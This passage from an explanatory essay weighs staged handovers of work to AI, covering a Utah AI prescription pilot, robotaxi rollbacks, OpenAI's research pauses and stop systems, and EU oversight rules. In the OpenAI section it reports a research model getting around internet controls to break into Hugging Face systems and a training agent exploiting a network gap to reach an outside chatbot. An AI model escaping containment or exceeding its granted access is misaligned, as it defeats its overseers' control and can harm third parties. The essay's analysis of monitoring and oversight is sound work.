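A staged handover is meant to reveal such mistakes while it is still easy to go back. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

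If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, which is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 patients | In 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | More than 99% |
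| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot should therefore reveal common faults but could easily miss rare ones. That may be good enough for acne creams. If a wrong prescription cost $100 to correct, a 0.6% failure rate would cost an average of 60 cents per patient. If each failure cost $500,000, like the deleted database in the earlier example, the same rate would cost an average of $3,000 per patient, and 500 cases without a failure would be far too few.

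The weekly samples add evidence slowly. If the physician checks 20 patients a week, it will take another 125 weeks to reach 3,000 reviews, the number needed to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%. If Nolla replaces the model in the meantime, the earlier reviews will be weaker evidence about the new one.

The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every failure, but a bad reaction may take weeks to appear, and the physician may approve a prescription with little thought. From the 101st patient on, the physician reviews prescriptions after they are issued instead of approving them first, and so can correct a bad one but no longer prevent it.

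### Stages don't have to be gradual

The billing firm handles so many cases that it would reach 500 in two weeks. But in the earlier example of a hidden fault, customers' complaints took three months to reveal it, and processing more cases wouldn't have made them arrive sooner. The firm needs a stage long enough for complaints to come in and small enough to limit the harm in the meantime.

Suppose a firm's staff cost $12 a case and a sound agent costs $2, errors included, but every faulty case costs $100 more than if staff had handled it. The firm can hand over all cases overnight, move another 10% to the agent each month, or give the agent 10% for three months and then the rest at once.

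| | Overnight | 10% more each month | 10% for three months, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases before the firm finds out | 3,000 | 600 | 300 |
| Cost of the delay if the agent is sound | $0 | $45,000 | $27,000 |

The last plan is better on both counts than the gradual one, even though it ends in an abrupt cutover. It beats switching overnight if the chance of a hidden fault is more than about 9%, compared with about 16% for the gradual plan. These figures assume the firm would find the fault after three months under any of the plans. A rarer fault might not show up among 100 cases a month, so a firm that feared one would need a larger trial.

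Delay harms customers too. If staff make errors in 2% of cases and the agent in 1%, the gradual plan leads to 45 extra wrong decisions and the three-month trial to 27. For billing disputes that harm is minor, but with a medical system it could be serious. If 10,000 patients a year face a 2% risk of serious harm, and an AI would halve that risk, each year of delay means 100 more people are seriously harmed.

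### Taking the driver out of the car

Robotaxi companies have staged their handovers for longer than most companies. They began with a safety driver who could take the wheel, then let some cars drive without one, and later opened those cars to the public. California requires a separate permit for each of these steps.

Road deaths are so rare that no company could wait for statistical proof of safety before removing the driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour. The calculation is the same as the one for Utah, with a failure rate of about one death per 100 million miles.

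Companies can learn faster from events that happen more often, such as minor crashes and safety driver takeovers. That works if serious crashes have the same causes as minor ones. It would work less well for judging the risk that an agent deletes a database, because a company can't tell from the number of wrong refunds whether the agent has access to a token it shouldn't have.

A handover can be reversed, as when the robotaxi company Cruise put human drivers back in its cars. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. In 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix with people behind the wheel, but its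 owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Putting drivers back was fairly easy because plenty of people can drive. People with the billing clerks' knowledge are harder to hire. Cruise's reversal also depended on an outside body that could order it to stop, and most firms that hand office work to agents have no such body.

Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, says its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025 and had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. If that is right, keeping its safety drivers for years longer would also have led to more injuries, provided that the expense of employing them kept the service small and people drove themselves instead.

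### Stopping the models at OpenAI

OpenAI is a harder test of whether an organisation can stop, because by October 2026 its agents ran for several workdays for each workday a researcher worked. It stopped parts of its research at least three times that year.

In July, one of OpenAI's research models got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload whether to resume. In August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest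 planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The third pause followed an incident on September 20, described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job until 2.5 hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

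Detection was fast, and most of the delay came afterwards. Under a rule OpenAI set out in August for its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It isn't clear whether September's alert was in that category, but if it was, staff took far longer than the rule allowed.

OpenAI has since described a much faster way to stop in *Control Room*. A central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. According to 日本時事新聞, it works even if researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. This matters when too many agents are working together for anyone to stop them one by one, as when OpenAI used 10,000 to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

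But the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to act. In September, a halt that fast would have helped little unless someone had also decided sooner. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision in that case. Even so, no stop button would help against damage as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

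OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In research, it works in an isolated environment. In internal deployment, staff use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI regards this move as a major change in risk. These stages differ mainly in what the model can reach, whereas Utah's differ in how closely a person checks it. The billing firm could combine the two approaches by letting its agent first read accounts, then propose refunds, then issue refunds under $50, and later issue larger ones.

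OpenAI has already moved a model back a stage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. In September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

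The company has made less progress in saying what evidence should be enough to continue. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

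These pauses are good evidence that a heavily automated company can halt expensive work, at least when its leaders are alarmed enough. They don't show that its staff could do the agents' work themselves. OpenAI mostly paused the training and testing of new models, and its published accounts don't describe researchers going back to writing all their own code. Agent use per researcher was higher in October than in August, so the pauses don't seem to have made the company rely less on agents.

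The distinction matters more for a service than for research. Research can wait 11 days, but the billing firm would receive more than 350 new disputes in that time. If the clerks had gone, the firm could still stop the agent, but unanswered disputes would accumulate and give it a strong reason to turn the agent back on.

### Paying for a way back

The most direct way to avoid this is to keep some people on the task. If the billing firm required staff to handle 20% of disputes, those 200 cases a month would cost $12 each instead of $2, adding $24,000 a year. At the error rates above, the rule would also lead to two more wrong decisions a month. In return, the firm would have people who could train others. If that reduced the cost of going back from $240,000 to $60,000, the rule would pay for itself when the chance of needing to go back was more than about 13% a year.

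That estimate makes the rule look better than it is, because a team that handles 200 disputes a month can't suddenly handle 1,000. The firm would still need a plan for the first few weeks, such as overtime or settling small claims automatically in the customer's favour. The rule works best if staff get a random selection of cases, so that they stay in practice on routine ones.

Practice with the agent switched off is cheaper. If staff decided 50 disputes a month by themselves, the extra cost would be about $500. Practice maintains skills and can also expose other problems. A clerk might discover that her password no longer works, or that someone has removed a screen she needs because only the agent was using the system. But 50 cases a month might keep only one or two people in practice.

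Random audits cost more per case than the agent does, because a person has to decide each case again. Auditing 100 disputes a month at $12 each would cost $1,200. As with Utah's first 100 patients, a month without errors would show only that the error rate was probably below 3%. To catch expensive mistakes, the firm would do better to choose cases by refund size. If 5% of disputes involve large refunds, checking all 50 each month would cost $600, though it would miss a dangerous action in a case that looked ordinary.

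Automated monitoring can cover everything. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. If the billing agent's $1 a case were all computing, monitoring would add 20 cents, a tenth of the $2 for a human checker in the earlier example. But monitoring doesn't give the firm anyone who could take over.

### The duty of human oversight in Europe

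The European Union's AI Act will require some firms to pay for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

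These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The delay gives firms and standards bodies time to prepare, but firms can hand over many high-risk tasks before the duties take effect.

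The Act doesn't generally require a person to check each output. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other uses, one trained person with a stop button might satisfy the law while supervising thousands of decisions a day. The Act requires overseers to be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust machines too much, but the experiments on complacency suggest that awareness alone doesn't help much.

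The requirement for authority could be more valuable. Officials kept Robodebt running for years after the public had noticed its errors, and Commonwealth Bank's staff needed a union to get the bank's errors corrected. Someone who understands the task and can stop the system without asking permission would help in both situations. The Act may not cover a scheme like Robodebt, though, because its definition of AI probably excludes systems that only follow fixed rules written by people. Ordinary billing disputes are also outside the high-risk list, so the billing firm could legally hand over every case and keep nobody who knows how to settle one.
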